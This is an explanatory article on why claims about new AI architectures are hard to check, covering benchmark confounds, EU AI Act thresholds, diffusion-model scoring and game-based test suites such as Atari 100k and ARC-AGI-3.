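# Benchmark gaps for new model architectures: why capability claims are hard to check without standard test suites

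## What a claim about a new architecture asserts and how it is usually checked

In machine learning, a model's architecture specifies which calculations it performs on an input, in what order, and how the results of one step feed the next. Developers must also choose the model's size, counted in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it, often billions of them), and train it. The training recipe is everything besides the architecture that shapes the trained model, including the data, any augmentation (altered copies of training examples), the optimiser that adjusts the parameters after each error, the tuning of settings, and refinement loops in which the model revises its own answers. Two teams can therefore build systems of very different ability from the same architecture.

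Most large language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and uses a mechanism called attention to weigh how relevant each token is to the others. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many. This is one reason people look for alternatives. A state space model reads a sequence in order and carries forward a summary of fixed size, so the work grows only in proportion to the length, but the summary may lose details. A diffusion language model starts from a passage of masked or scrambled tokens and corrects many positions at once over several rounds. An active inference agent, based on a theory from neuroscience, maintains an explicit probabilistic model of its surroundings and updates it with each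 observation. It selects actions that it calculates should reduce uncertainty or lead to outcomes its designers have marked as preferred.

Developers of new architectures make capability claims, which are statements that a system, or a kind of system, can do some class of tasks to some standard. Most of the difficulty in checking these claims arises when they are about a kind of system.

### Three claims in one announcement

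In a hypothetical example, a start-up announces Tern, a model with 10 million parameters and a new architecture. Tern solved 81% of 500 train-timetabling puzzles, while a transformer of the same size solved 64%. The start-up concludes in its press release that the new architecture reasons better than transformers do.

That conclusion combines a score claim (this trained system got 81% on these puzzles), a causal claim (the architecture produced the advantage) and a generality claim (the advantage will hold on other tasks and in larger models). Each could be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

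The score claim is the easiest to check. The 500 puzzles and the rule for marking them form a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. An outsider needs the puzzles, the rule, the number of attempts each system had, and access to the models. The puzzles should also be held-out tasks, meaning the developers could not see them while building the system. If the same timetables were in Tern's training data, its 81% score may reflect little more than recall.

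A lucky draw of puzzles is a poor explanation for the 17-point gap between Tern and the transformer. If the puzzles are a random draw from a larger supply, the standard error of a proportion *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/500), or about 1.8 percentage points for Tern and 2.1 for the transformer. The gap itself has a standard error of about 2.8 points. This calculation leaves out variation between training runs. Retraining Tern from a different random starting point might give 76% or 84%, and only repeated runs would show how much the score varies.

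Even a solid benchmark score is not a direct measure of capability. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić et al., 2025), a survey of more than 125 papers, distinguishes direct observations, such as a percentage on a benchmark, from constructs, the underlying factors that would explain the behaviour. The claim that Tern can schedule trains is about a construct, so it goes beyond the observed score of 81%.

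The causal claim needs an experiment that the press release does not contain. The baseline, the system against which a developer compares the new one, was a transformer with ordinary training. Tern's training set held twenty reshuffled copies of every practice puzzle, and the transformer's held none. The architecture and the recipe both differ, so the 17 points could come from either. To tell them apart, someone has to train both architectures under both recipes on a matched budget, which means giving the systems the same amount of a stated resource such as data, computation, parameters or tuning. Suppose the results come out like this:

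| | Ordinary recipe | Tern's recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 64% | 77% |
| Tern's architecture | 67% | 81% |

Tern's recipe raises the transformer's score by 13 points, and the new architecture adds 4 more. Most of the claimed advantage therefore came from reshuffling puzzles, which any transformer developer could do. The remaining 4 points are 20 puzzles out of 500, with a standard error of about 2.6 points, so they may be due to chance. A puzzle-by-puzzle comparison or a larger test might show whether they are.

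Researchers can also test one part of a design with an ablation, in which they remove or replace that part, retrain the model, and measure the change in the score. If a new memory module accounts for Tern's 4-point gain, replacing it with a standard layer of the same size should lower the score by about 4 points. If the score doesn't change, the start-up's explanation is wrong, even though it reported the score correctly.

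Burden and colleagues distinguish evaluating a self-contained system from evaluating a component or an algorithm. Evaluators typically judge components and algorithms by their effect across several systems that use them. An architecture seems to belong in the second category, and one trained model, however well it scores, is a single instance of that architecture.

The table doesn't show how the architecture would perform on crosswords or computer code, or in a model a hundred times larger. Checking the generality claim for other tasks requires a wider set of tests, preferably chosen before anyone knew the results and including kinds of task the developers did not have in mind. Checking it for scale requires matched pairs of models at increasing sizes. If Tern's architecture leads an equally trained transformer by 4 points at 10 million parameters, by 2 at 100 million and by nothing at 1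 billion, the sensible forecast for 100 billion is no advantage, though that forecast could be wrong. An architecture that trails in small models may also lead in large ones, so a poor early result does not refute the claim. Most small developers cannot afford large training runs, so their generality claims are often conjectures, which is fine as long as they say so.

### What a shared test makes possible

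Burden and colleagues trace benchmarking to the Common Task Framework of the 1980s. Its central idea is that if the test conditions stay constant, any difference between two systems' responses must come from the systems themselves. In practice, a harness keeps the conditions constant. This software presents tasks, collects outputs and scores them the same way for every system. Someone who doubts Tern's 81% can connect the model to the harness, run the puzzles, and compare the result with the scores other groups obtained for older systems under the same conditions. Where developers publish results item by item, the doubter can also see which puzzles each system failed.

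An evaluation harness does not control for how the systems were trained. A difference in benchmark scores therefore reflects the whole trained system, including its training recipe. Even a perfectly run shared benchmark can show only that one system scores higher than another, not that its architecture caused the difference.

A single benchmark also covers only a small part of what a system might do. A task suite is a collection of benchmarks or environments that its makers intend people to run and report as a whole, such as the Arcade Learning Environment, a set of Atari games. Reporting the whole suite matters because developers who do so have to include the tasks their system does badly as well as those it does well.

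Much of this disappears when each developer picks its own tests. Suppose a second start-up announces Plover, which scores 74% on a set of mazes the company designed. Nobody can say whether Tern or Plover is more capable, because neither has been tested on the other's benchmark. Each company also ran its own baseline, and each had more reason to tune the new model than the old one. The mazes are a purpose-built benchmark, one that a system's developers created and then tested it on, so no earlier scores exist for comparison. Readers also cannot tell how many other puzzles the company tried first. Selective demonstration means reporting the tasks, runs or comparisons that favour a system and leaving out the rest. It can happen without any intent to mislead, because a team tends to keep working on the problems where its idea shows promise and so has results for those problems when it publishes.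 Outsiders can fill in some of the missing comparisons if they can get the model. With a closed model, such as the language model SubQ, they depend on whatever access the developer grants.

Shared benchmarks also have weaknesses. Burden and colleagues point to contamination, where public test items end up in training data, and overfitting, where repeated testing leads developers to optimise for one test. Results also depend on the distribution of items in the benchmark and may not hold for other distributions. Developers of unusual architectures can also object that the people who wrote the established tests had a different kind of system in mind. That objection is often fair and can justify a new test, but outsiders still lack a comparison with other systems.

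### Who relies on these claims

People who read an announcement like Tern's want different things from it. For a railway company that needs timetables, the score claim is enough, provided that its own timetables resemble the puzzles. The company has no reason to care whether the architecture or the reshuffled training data produced the score. A researcher deciding what to build on cares mostly about this question, since a mistaken causal claim can lead to months of work on the wrong component. Funders often have to decide before anyone has trained a large version, so they are relying on the generality claim, which has the least evidence.

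Burden and colleagues note that developers and regulators use "capability evaluations" to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, while companies adopting AI use the term for tests of whether a system can automate a given task. Safety work often looks for the worst case, which is hard to infer from an average score. Underestimates matter to a safety team as much as exaggeration does, because if a system scores poorly on a test that does not suit its design, the team may wrongly conclude that it lacks a dangerous ability.

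Evidence of a model's capabilities has legal consequences in the European Union. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, so a timetable solver like Tern would not qualify. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. *Article 51*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, puts a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", as evaluated with appropriate technical tools "including indicators and benchmarks". The European Commission can also place a model in the class if it decides the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities once training has taken more than 10²⁵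 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps.

When the Commission decides on equivalence, it has to consider seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, gives in full:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the data set
- the computation that went into training, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy
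- the types of input and output, with the state-of-the-art thresholds for each
- benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including how many tasks it can do without additional training, how well it adapts to new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it has access to
- its reach in the EU market, with a presumption of high impact at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end-users

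This wording is current. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the official text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no changes to Articles 51 to 55 or Annex XIII.

The computation threshold fits new architectures poorly. A transformer might need 3 × 10²⁵ operations to reach a given level of capability and so cross the threshold, while a new design that reached the same level with a tenth of the computation would stay under it. The Act partly addresses this problem by directing the Commission to amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks when developments such as "algorithmic improvements" make that necessary. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Their concern was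 that tens of models would soon pass a threshold dating from 2023, whereas the concern with a more efficient architecture is that a capable model would never reach it.

Classifying a model below the threshold as a systemic risk would depend largely on evidence of its capabilities, but Annex XIII does not specify a benchmark or a passing score. Once a model is in the systemic-risk class, its provider must evaluate it using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". However, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models and was pointing providers to a code of practice instead. The Act's documentation rules let providers report results from public evaluation protocols "or otherwise of other evaluation methodologies", which leaves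 room for developers to choose their own tests.

The EU's AI Office can now ask model providers about those tests. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. The office can also demand access to the models, but *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit's staff at 36, too few to rerun every developer's tests.

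## Why existing tests do not fit some new architectures

Developers sometimes choose their own tests because the established ones do not suit their system. Benchmark designers decide what input a system receives, what output it may return, what information it may have beforehand and how the result is scored. Those choices may make it impossible to run the test on an unusual system. Even if the test can be run, the system may get an ordinary score because none of the tasks require its particular strength.

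### Assumptions built into a test

Most shared benchmarks for language models use text, and most for game-playing agents use pixels. Tern, the hypothetical timetable solver, reads a grid of trains and stations, so it cannot attempt an exam question written in English. Its developers could add a language model to translate the question, but the score would then partly measure the translator. Similarly, a planner that reasons about objects needs a separate program to find them in the pixels, and errors in that program can lower the score even when the planning is good.

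A test can also exclude a system by requiring output the system cannot produce. In September 2026 the start-up TypeSafe released Jev, a model that chooses among options the user lists. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), presents it as a new class of model with a new architecture and says that it "gives up string generation". Such a model cannot be tested on writing essays or computer code.

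Evaluators also tend to assume that learning ends before the test begins. A typical harness loads a model, keeps its parameters fixed and presents each item independently. This makes results repeatable, since the order of the items has no effect. An active inference agent, however, is meant to keep learning. Evaluators who reset it after each item remove the ability its designers care most about. If they let it keep learning, its score depends on the order of the items, and it may learn quirks of the test that are useless elsewhere. If its accuracy climbs steadily from 40% at the start of a test to 80% at the end, the overall score of 60% is a poor measure of its ability at either point, and a curve of accuracy over time would be more informative.

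Doing well on broad knowledge tests requires large-scale pretraining, meaning general training on a huge body of text before any specialised training. A system can answer questions on law, medicine and history only if its developers trained it on texts about those subjects. A small team with a promising architecture usually can't afford pretraining on that scale, so a low score may reflect the team's budget rather than the architecture.

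Developers usually train game-playing agents with reinforcement learning, in which they supply a number, called a reward, that rises when the agent does well. An active inference agent works from preferred outcomes instead, so its designers have to turn the game's score into preferences. Two teams could do this differently and get different results from the same algorithm.

Measurements of speed and cost usually assume that a model runs on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out large batches of identical calculations quickly. Neuromorphic chips, which engineers model loosely on the brain, contain units that stay idle until a signal reaches them, so they use little energy when there are few signals. A GPU can simulate a network built for these chips and produce the same answers, but it loses most of the energy saving. A simple count of arithmetic operations doesn't measure that saving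 either, because it includes multiplications by zero that a neuromorphic chip would skip.

### Scoring an answer by its probability

Many language benchmarks depend on an implicit assumption that the model can assign a probability to a given text. In HellaSwag, for example, a model has to pick the most plausible ending for a short passage. The test harness normally calculates the probability the model assigns to each ending and counts the most probable one as the model's choice, so the model doesn't have to write anything.

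For a transformer that writes from left to right, this calculation is exact. If the question is *q* and the answer consists of the tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, then

log *p*(*a* | *q*) = Σᵢ log *p*(*a*ᵢ | *q*, *a*₁ … *a*ᵢ₋₁)

In a single run, the model gives each token a probability based on everything before it, and the harness adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. Some harnesses also divide by the answer's length, so that length alone does not lower the score.

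A masked diffusion language model has no fixed order. Its developers train it by hiding random tokens and having it predict them from the visible ones. If it writes by revealing one token at a time in random order, the probability that it produces a given answer is an average over all possible orders:

*p*(*a* | *q*) = average over orders of Πᵢ *p*(token revealed at step *i* | *q*, tokens already revealed)

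Computing the exact value for an answer of *n* tokens requires running the network on every possible pattern of hidden tokens, of which there are 2ⁿ − 1. That is one run for a one-token answer such as "B", 1,023 for ten tokens and about 10¹⁵ for fifty.

Researchers therefore usually calculate a lower bound. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so

log *p*(*a* | *q*) ≥ average over orders of Σᵢ log *p*(token revealed at step *i* | *q*, tokens already revealed)

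Researchers can estimate the bound by sampling. For each sample, they pick a random whole number *k* from 1 to *n*, hide *k* randomly chosen tokens of the answer, add up the log-probabilities the model gives to the hidden tokens, and multiply the sum by *n*/*k*. They then average the results over many samples, which leaves some random error in the estimate.

The bound can change which answer wins. Take two candidate answers of two tokens each:

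| | Left token first | Right token first | Exact probability | Value from the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Answer B | 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22 | 0.44 × 0.5 = 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The model is more likely to produce A, but a harness that uses the bound will record B as its choice. A perfectly consistent model would get the same product in both orders, and the bound would equal the exact probability. Trained networks are not perfectly consistent, and the gap between the bound and the exact probability varies from answer to answer. Many diffusion models also reveal several tokens at once or start with the positions they are surest of, so the random-order probability does not describe how they generate text in practice.

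Nie and colleagues (2025) introduced LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, in *Large Language Diffusion Models*. They scored some benchmarks with the sampled bound and others by having the model write out its answer. The procedure above gave stable results with 128 draws per answer, while a version that hid each token independently needed more than 1,000. A left-to-right model needs one run for the same item.

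Comparing probabilities directly puts the diffusion model at a disadvantage, because its calculated log-probability is only a lower bound on the true value, while the transformer's is exact. If the diffusion model still scores higher, the win is real, apart from sampling error, but if it scores lower, the bound may account for part of the gap. For example, *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai et al., 2025) reported that when training text was scarce and both kinds of model went over it many times, the diffusion models eventually predicted unseen text better.

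An alternative is to let both models write and then judge the text, but this has its own problems. Some researchers used another left-to-right model to measure how predictable the samples were. *Masked Diffusion Models Are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models and Exploit Inaccurate Categorical Sampling* (Zheng et al., 2025) traced some of the good results on this measure to a rounding problem. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic made the diffusion models choose likely tokens too often. This made their text less varied and therefore easier to predict, which inflated the newer architecture's scores.

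The choice of measure can also decide whether diffusion models look efficient. Feng and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model* that a masked diffusion model can reach nearly optimal perplexity, an average measure of how well it predicts tokens, in a number of rounds that does not grow with the length of the text. If the whole sequence has to be correct, as in a chain of reasoning, the number of rounds may have to grow in proportion to the length, which would remove most of the speed advantage. For most practical purposes, the fairest comparison is probably to mark finished answers to the same questions and report how many rounds the diffusion model took, along with time and cost. This takes more computation than probability scoring, which was appealing in large part because it needed so little.

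### The complaint from active inference researchers

In a 2024 research roadmap, VERSES, a company that develops active inference systems, objected that its researchers had to compete on benchmarks "set up by and for the deep learning community", meaning researchers who work with large neural networks. In the company's view, these benchmarks often involve no noise, give the agent all the relevant information and have a clear reward. An active inference agent is supposed to be good at acting under uncertainty, and a task without uncertainty cannot test this ability.

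The complaint is partly valid, but it does not explain a bad score. An agent that copes well with hidden information should also manage when nothing is hidden. A test with no hidden information may not show the agent's advantage over other systems, but it does not put the agent at a disadvantage. Some established tests also do not favour data-hungry neural networks. VERSES chose Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games, because it limits each agent to 100,000 steps of play while it learns, which disadvantages methods that need years of practice.

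The same roadmap said critics had asked to see active inference tested against deep learning on standard benchmarks, and it called the request "fair". Along with Atari 100k, it committed VERSES to image-classification tests and to Melting Pot, a contest for groups of agents, which it described as a compromise until more naturalistic benchmarks existed. It also proposed a harder version of the Atari test that allowed a tenth of the play, roughly 12 minutes.

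### *The Evaluation Trap*

*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) turns complaints like this into a general theory. To test a capability, designers must decide what counts as evidence of it, which commits them to a theory of what the capability is. Suppose they test reasoning with a set of puzzles. Developers improve their systems on the puzzles, and other researchers treat the scores as measures of reasoning. In time, the field comes to use "reasoning" to mean whatever the high-scoring systems do, so an architecture that reasons in another way looks like a failure.

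Kalaitzidis calls this the circularity problem and separates it from contamination and from Goodhart's law. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it, and it assumes that the real goal stays fixed while the measure drifts away. In the circular case, the goal itself changes, so researchers in the field have trouble noticing that anything is missing and respond to failures with more data and longer training.

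The proposed remedy is a four-step audit. The auditor states the capability as its developers claim it, identifies the theory behind the claim, works out what that theory requires of the system and its surroundings, and checks whether the test can distinguish the real capability from a simpler way of getting the same results. A test fails the audit if a system without the required mechanism can pass it, or if it cannot single out a system that has the mechanism.

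Kalaitzidis applies the audit to *Why AI Systems Don't Learn and What to Do About It* (2026), in which Dupoux, LeCun and Malik propose an architecture for "autonomous learning". One part learns by observing, another learns by acting, and a third switches between them. The researchers would test the whole system by comparing how many trials it and a person need to learn a new task, and by counting the hours of exposure it needs to reach a child's level of language.

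Kalaitzidis argues that these tests do not measure what the proposal is about. The proposal draws on cybernetics, a field that treats learning as the correction of errors through continuous feedback from the surroundings. A system might learn a new task in few trials because of such feedback, or because its pretraining already covered many similar tasks, and the number of trials would be the same in both cases. Kalaitzidis proposes cutting off the feedback during the test to see whether learning gets worse. This is a good suggestion that other developers could use.

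The paper names five ways in which a test can fail the audit:

- In proxy substitution, a system succeeds on a stand-in task by exploiting statistical regularities.
- Architectural indistinguishability means that a design which cannot contain the mechanism at all, such as a network with fixed weights where the claim is about live feedback, gets the same score as one that has it.
- Context blindness arises when the conditions never vary, so that success may be specific to one task.
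- Criterion leakage occurs when evaluators take a match with a human figure, such as learning speed, as proof of a human-like process.
- An approximation ceiling exists when every test condition lies within the range the system was built for, and failures outside it never show up.

Proxy substitution and criterion leakage overlap a good deal, and Kalaitzidis finds both in the same two tests.

The argument is weaker as a case against outcome tests in general. For a buyer like the railway company, a test on its own timetables is enough, whatever mechanism Tern uses. Mechanisms matter when someone wants to explain a result or predict behaviour in new conditions. Kalaitzidis partly accepts this by making prediction the test of the method. If ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in new conditions at least as well as the audit's criteria, the method should be dropped. The paper contains no experiments,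 so it does not make this comparison, and it presents its criteria as candidates that still need validation.

Requiring a test to single out one mechanism is also very strict, since different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. The result of the audit depends heavily on which theory the auditor holds the developers to. Kalaitzidis measures the proposal against cybernetics and against accounts that treat learning as inseparable from a person's tools, culture and surroundings. The paper itself says these accounts undermine the idea of a single autonomous agent, so it is hard to see what architecture could meet that standard. Kalaitzidis answers that developers who appeal to a tradition must keep what is essential to it. This is reasonable, but they could drop the appeal and keep the architecture.

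New kinds of model have beaten established ones on existing tests, which is evidence against the strongest version of the circularity argument. In 2012 a deep neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest, which other methods had led when it began two years earlier. In 2017 the transformer set records on translation tests that earlier kinds of network had dominated. However, both models could be run on those tests without any change of format, so these examples are weak evidence about systems that cannot.

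Any developer can also use this argument to dismiss a poor score by saying that the test is based on the wrong theory. If a developer rejects every shared test for that reason, nobody can check its claims. The objection is much more credible if the developer raises it before seeing the results and proposes an alternative test that can be run on rival systems and that its own system could fail.

### Suites for new kinds of system

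Neuromorphic computing dates from the 1980s, but its researchers took decades to build a shared benchmark. Research groups long reported results on tasks and measures they chose themselves. A large collaboration of academic and industrial researchers published the first version of NeuroBench in 2023. Yik and colleagues described the finished framework in *The NeuroBench Framework for Benchmarking Neuromorphic Computing Algorithms and Systems* (2025).

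NeuroBench deals with the hardware problem by separating algorithms from machines. Researchers without a neuromorphic chip can run an algorithm on an ordinary computer and report its accuracy, its memory use, how many of its units stay inactive, and how many operations it would need. Groups with working hardware measure speed and energy directly. The algorithm tasks include learning new spoken words from a few examples without forgetting old ones, predicting a monkey's movements from its brain signals, and finding objects with an event camera, which reports changes in brightness instead of complete pictures. Conventional neural networks can be tested on the same tasks, so a neuromorphic system has to show an advantage over them.

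Jev had a benchmark of its own within days. Systems like it became known as decision models. Given a customer's complaint, a decision model might choose the team to handle it, estimate whether it is urgent and rate how upset the customer is, with a probability for each option. Almeida dated the launch post 14 September 2026. Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class models* (2026) gives results from 20 September for 21 systems on 534 decisions. The site built and ran this benchmark, JevBench, itself, and gave equal weight to intelligence, calibration, speed and cost. (A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence.)

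Meanwhile, other developers were releasing open imitations of Jev, each with results on different benchmarks. Park (2026), in *Jev와 유사한 오픈소스 결정 모델에 대한 정리*, a Korean survey of these models, explains that this led apolinário, an engineer at the AI platform Hugging Face, to set up the unofficial Jev Decision Index. By early October it covered 70 models on the same 38 benchmarks, with public scoring code. Jev led with 57.91 points, but an ordinary language model, Gemma 4 31B, reached 57.33 with only a change in how its answers were read out. A gap that small gives little reason to think that these decisions need a new architecture. Park also found that a version of JevBench with images left Jev out because Jev could not accept images at the time.

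A different suite with a similar name comes from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models. It released the second version of its Decision Index on 8 November 2026 and increased the share based on private data from 25% to 45%, to make gaming harder. Version 2.1 has six parts, which Artificial Analysis runs itself:

| Part | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Paperclip | decisions and facts from 1,500 private documents | 30% |
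| EvalSafe-O\*NET-AA | judgements about workplace documents | 15% |
| When2Call | when to use an outside software tool | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience-Decision | knowledge, and admitting ignorance | 15% |
| HLE-MultiChoice | hard questions, with an option to decline | 15% |
| AA-Symmetry | whether rewording a question changes the answer | 15% |

The O\*NET part adapts a benchmark from TypeSafe, which developed the first decision model. It makes up 15% of the total, so it can't dominate the result.

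Ordinary language models can also take the tests. In November, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Haiku 5.5 a score of 77 and GPT-6 Luna 76, while the best decision models scored 73. Luna cost 15 times as much per task as Drex Max, one of those top decision models, and took about 40 times as long. A buyer can use these figures to weigh a few points of quality against a large saving, but can learn much less from them about architecture, because decision models share the form of their answers and not necessarily their design. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026), for instance, describes a decision service that runs on Luna.

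A suite designed around a new kind of system brings assumptions of its own. For five of the six parts, the score on each question is

50 × (1 + *c* − (*p* − *c*)²)

where *p* is the probability the model gives its chosen answer, and *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 99.5 points and a wrong one 9.5. An answer with almost no confidence behind it earns about 50 either way, so a model that is usually wrong can improve its score by declining to answer.

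Snap 1.3, a decision model from Subquadratic, took first place among decision models on 7 December, according to Artificial Analysis' *SubQ Snap 1.3 scores 77 on the Decision Index v2.1* (2026). Its score on HLE-MultiChoice had risen even though its accuracy had fallen from 9% to 2%, because it attempted 22% of the questions, down from 50%. That is an improvement for a business that passes uncertain cases to a person. But the index lists HLE-MultiChoice as its test of reasoning, and the higher score is misleading as a measure of reasoning.

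## Games and multi-domain suites as a common test

Games are useful for comparing systems with different designs. A neural network, a planning program and an active inference agent may share no components, but each can receive a picture of a game and return a move. Scoring is automatic, and people can play the same games, which gives researchers a human reference. Games also take little computing power to run, and connecting an agent to one old console gives researchers hundreds of different tasks through the same interface.

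It also helps that AI researchers did not make the games. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, argued that tests of general ability should use tasks that are varied, interesting enough to represent problems people might face in practice, and created by an independent party. Unlike purpose-built benchmarks, which fail the last condition by definition, commercial games meet it well because their designers wanted to entertain players and had no stake in any AI method.

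### The Arcade Learning Environment

The Arcade Learning Environment connects an agent to an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. By default, the agent receives the screen image, which is 160 pixels wide and 210 high with a palette of 128 colours. It responds with one of 18 actions, which are the nine joystick positions with or without the button. The software gives the agent the change in the game's score as its reward and signals when the game is over. It does not give the agent the rules or identify which object on the screen the agent controls.

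Bellemare and colleagues used five games, including Space Invaders, to design their methods and tune the settings. They then ran the final evaluation on 50 other games, drawn at random from a list of 123 suitable titles. On each game, an agent practised for 5,000 rounds and then played 500 more with learning switched off. The researchers repeated this 30 times and averaged the scores.

Under this split, the agent still trains on every test game, but the developers don't adjust the method to suit those games. One of the five methods, DISCO, tried to detect objects on the screen. It did reasonably well on the five development games and much worse on the rest, so results from the development games alone would have been misleading.

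Points in different games are not comparable, so researchers rescale them. If *s* is the agent's score, *r* the average score of random play and *h* the score of a reference human, then the human-normalised score is

*z* = (*s* − *r*) / (*h* − *r*)

On the normalised scale, random play scores 0 and the reference human scores 1. In the game H.E.R.O., random play averaged 712 points and the human averaged 6,087. An agent that read the console's memory instead of the screen averaged 3,281, so its normalised score was (3,281 − 712) / (6,087 − 712), or about 0.48.

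A normalised score depends heavily on the human used as the reference. Bellemare and colleagues used a beginner who had never played Atari games, and they offered the figures only as a rough guide. In the submarine game Seaquest, the beginner averaged 156 points, random play 108 and the best learning agent 665, which gives the agent a normalised score of 11.6. DeepMind researchers later hired a professional games tester who averaged about 20,000 points in Seaquest, and with the tester as the reference, 665 points give a normalised score of about 0.03. The formula fails in Boxing, where the beginner did slightly worse than random play. The denominator, which is the human score minus the random score, is then −1, and an agent that won by 44 points gets a normalised score of −45.

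Results also depend on what an agent may use besides the screen. The software can save and restore a game's state, so a planning program can try thousands of possible futures before each move. In Asterix, one such planner scored 290,700, while the best learning agent scored 987. The planner took about 15 seconds to choose each move and had a perfect simulator of the game, so the gap is weak evidence of which design learns better.

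Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) found in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that research groups using the same set of games had come to evaluate their agents very differently. Two scores for the same game are hard to compare if one agent practised ten times as long as the other, or if only one group ended a round when the player lost a life.

### Atari 100k

Atari 100k, a benchmark from 2019, fixes the amount of practice. An agent gets 100,000 steps in each of 26 Atari games. It normally holds each action for four frames, so at 60 frames per second this is a little under two hours of play per game. DeepMind's best-known early Atari agent, from 2015, practised each game for about 38 days of playing time.

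The test was meant to measure how much an agent learns from limited experience, called sample efficiency. This matters for robots and other systems that can't practise millions of times. VERSES chose the test for this reason and later built its own set of games, Gameworld 10k, around the stricter limit it had proposed.

The limit applies only to steps of play. An agent may train for days on the same two hours of experience, so a high score does not mean that learning took little computation. The 26 games were also ones that existing methods could already learn, which excluded some of the hardest, such as Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must do many things right before scoring at all. Atari 100k has no separate development games, so it lacks the protection in Bellemare and colleagues' protocol against researchers tuning a method on the same games they report. The agent EfficientZero passed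 the human reference on average in 2021, and since then the test has been more useful for comparing learning methods with each other than with people.

### Other ways to set up a game test

In general game playing, a program receives the rules of each game in a formal language that specifies the starting position, the legal moves and the conditions for winning. Stanford University set up a competition of this kind in 2005, and it ran every year until 2016. The programs played one another through a server, and developers could not rely on a program written for a single game such as chess. However, the test involved no images and supplied the rules, so it suited programs that search through possible moves and excluded networks that learn from pixels.

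Procedurally generated games keep the rules fixed while a program generates new levels. In Procgen, a set of 16 games that OpenAI released in 2019, an agent can practise on a few hundred levels and then be tested on new ones. If its score collapses on the new levels, it had memorised the old ones. Memorisation is harder to detect with Atari games, because the agent practises on the same game it is tested on.

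In Kaggle Game Arena, which Google launched in August 2025, language models play against each other. It started with chess and later added poker and Werewolf, a party game that involves bluffing. The opponents improve as new models join, so the test does not become too easy. But the resulting ratings show only how a model compares with the other entrants, so the top-rated model could still play badly.

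*AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a test meant to cover the full range of games people invent. The researchers started with the most popular titles on the Apple App Store and Steam and kept 100 in which a player can make progress within a few minutes. A language model rewrote each as a small browser game, and people played the drafts and asked for corrections until the game worked. This took about half an hour per game, so the researchers can keep adding new ones. They published 10% of the games and kept the rest private.

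In the study, 106 people each played ten of the 100 games for two minutes per game. Seven AI models played for the same amount of game time, but the game paused every second while the model processed recent screenshots, updated its notes and chose its next moves. The best model reached 8.5% of the median human score, averaged over all 100 games. On 30–40% of the games, models made almost no progress. Slow reactions were probably not the main cause of the low scores, since the models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games.

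These figures are from early 2026 and cover models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so they probably understate what current models can do. The test also separated the models from people much better than from each other, since the differences between the top six models were not statistically significant. Showing that a new architecture beats a transformer by a few points would require more games or more runs.

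The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs AI competitions, withheld even the goal of the game in the test it described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The designs compare as follows:

| Test | What the player has beforehand | What is new in the test | What the score is relative to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari 100k | 100,000 steps of practice on the same game | little | random play and a human |
| General game playing | the full written rules | the game | opponents |
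| Procgen | practice on other levels | the levels | practice levels, or other agents |
| Kaggle Game Arena | the rules, and usually much reading about the game | the opponent's moves | other models |
| AI GameStore | a written description | the adapted game | the median human score |
| ARC-AGI-3 | a list of possible actions | the rules and the goal | the number of moves people needed |

### ARC-AGI-3

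ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small puzzle games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and can press up to five keys and an undo key, or click any cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nothing happens between moves, so fast reflexes don't help. Each game has several levels. The first is easy enough to teach the basics, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The foundation published 25 of the games, which contain 183 levels according to *Schema* (2026), a paper on a system for playing them. It keeps 55 for testing companies' models and another 55 for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

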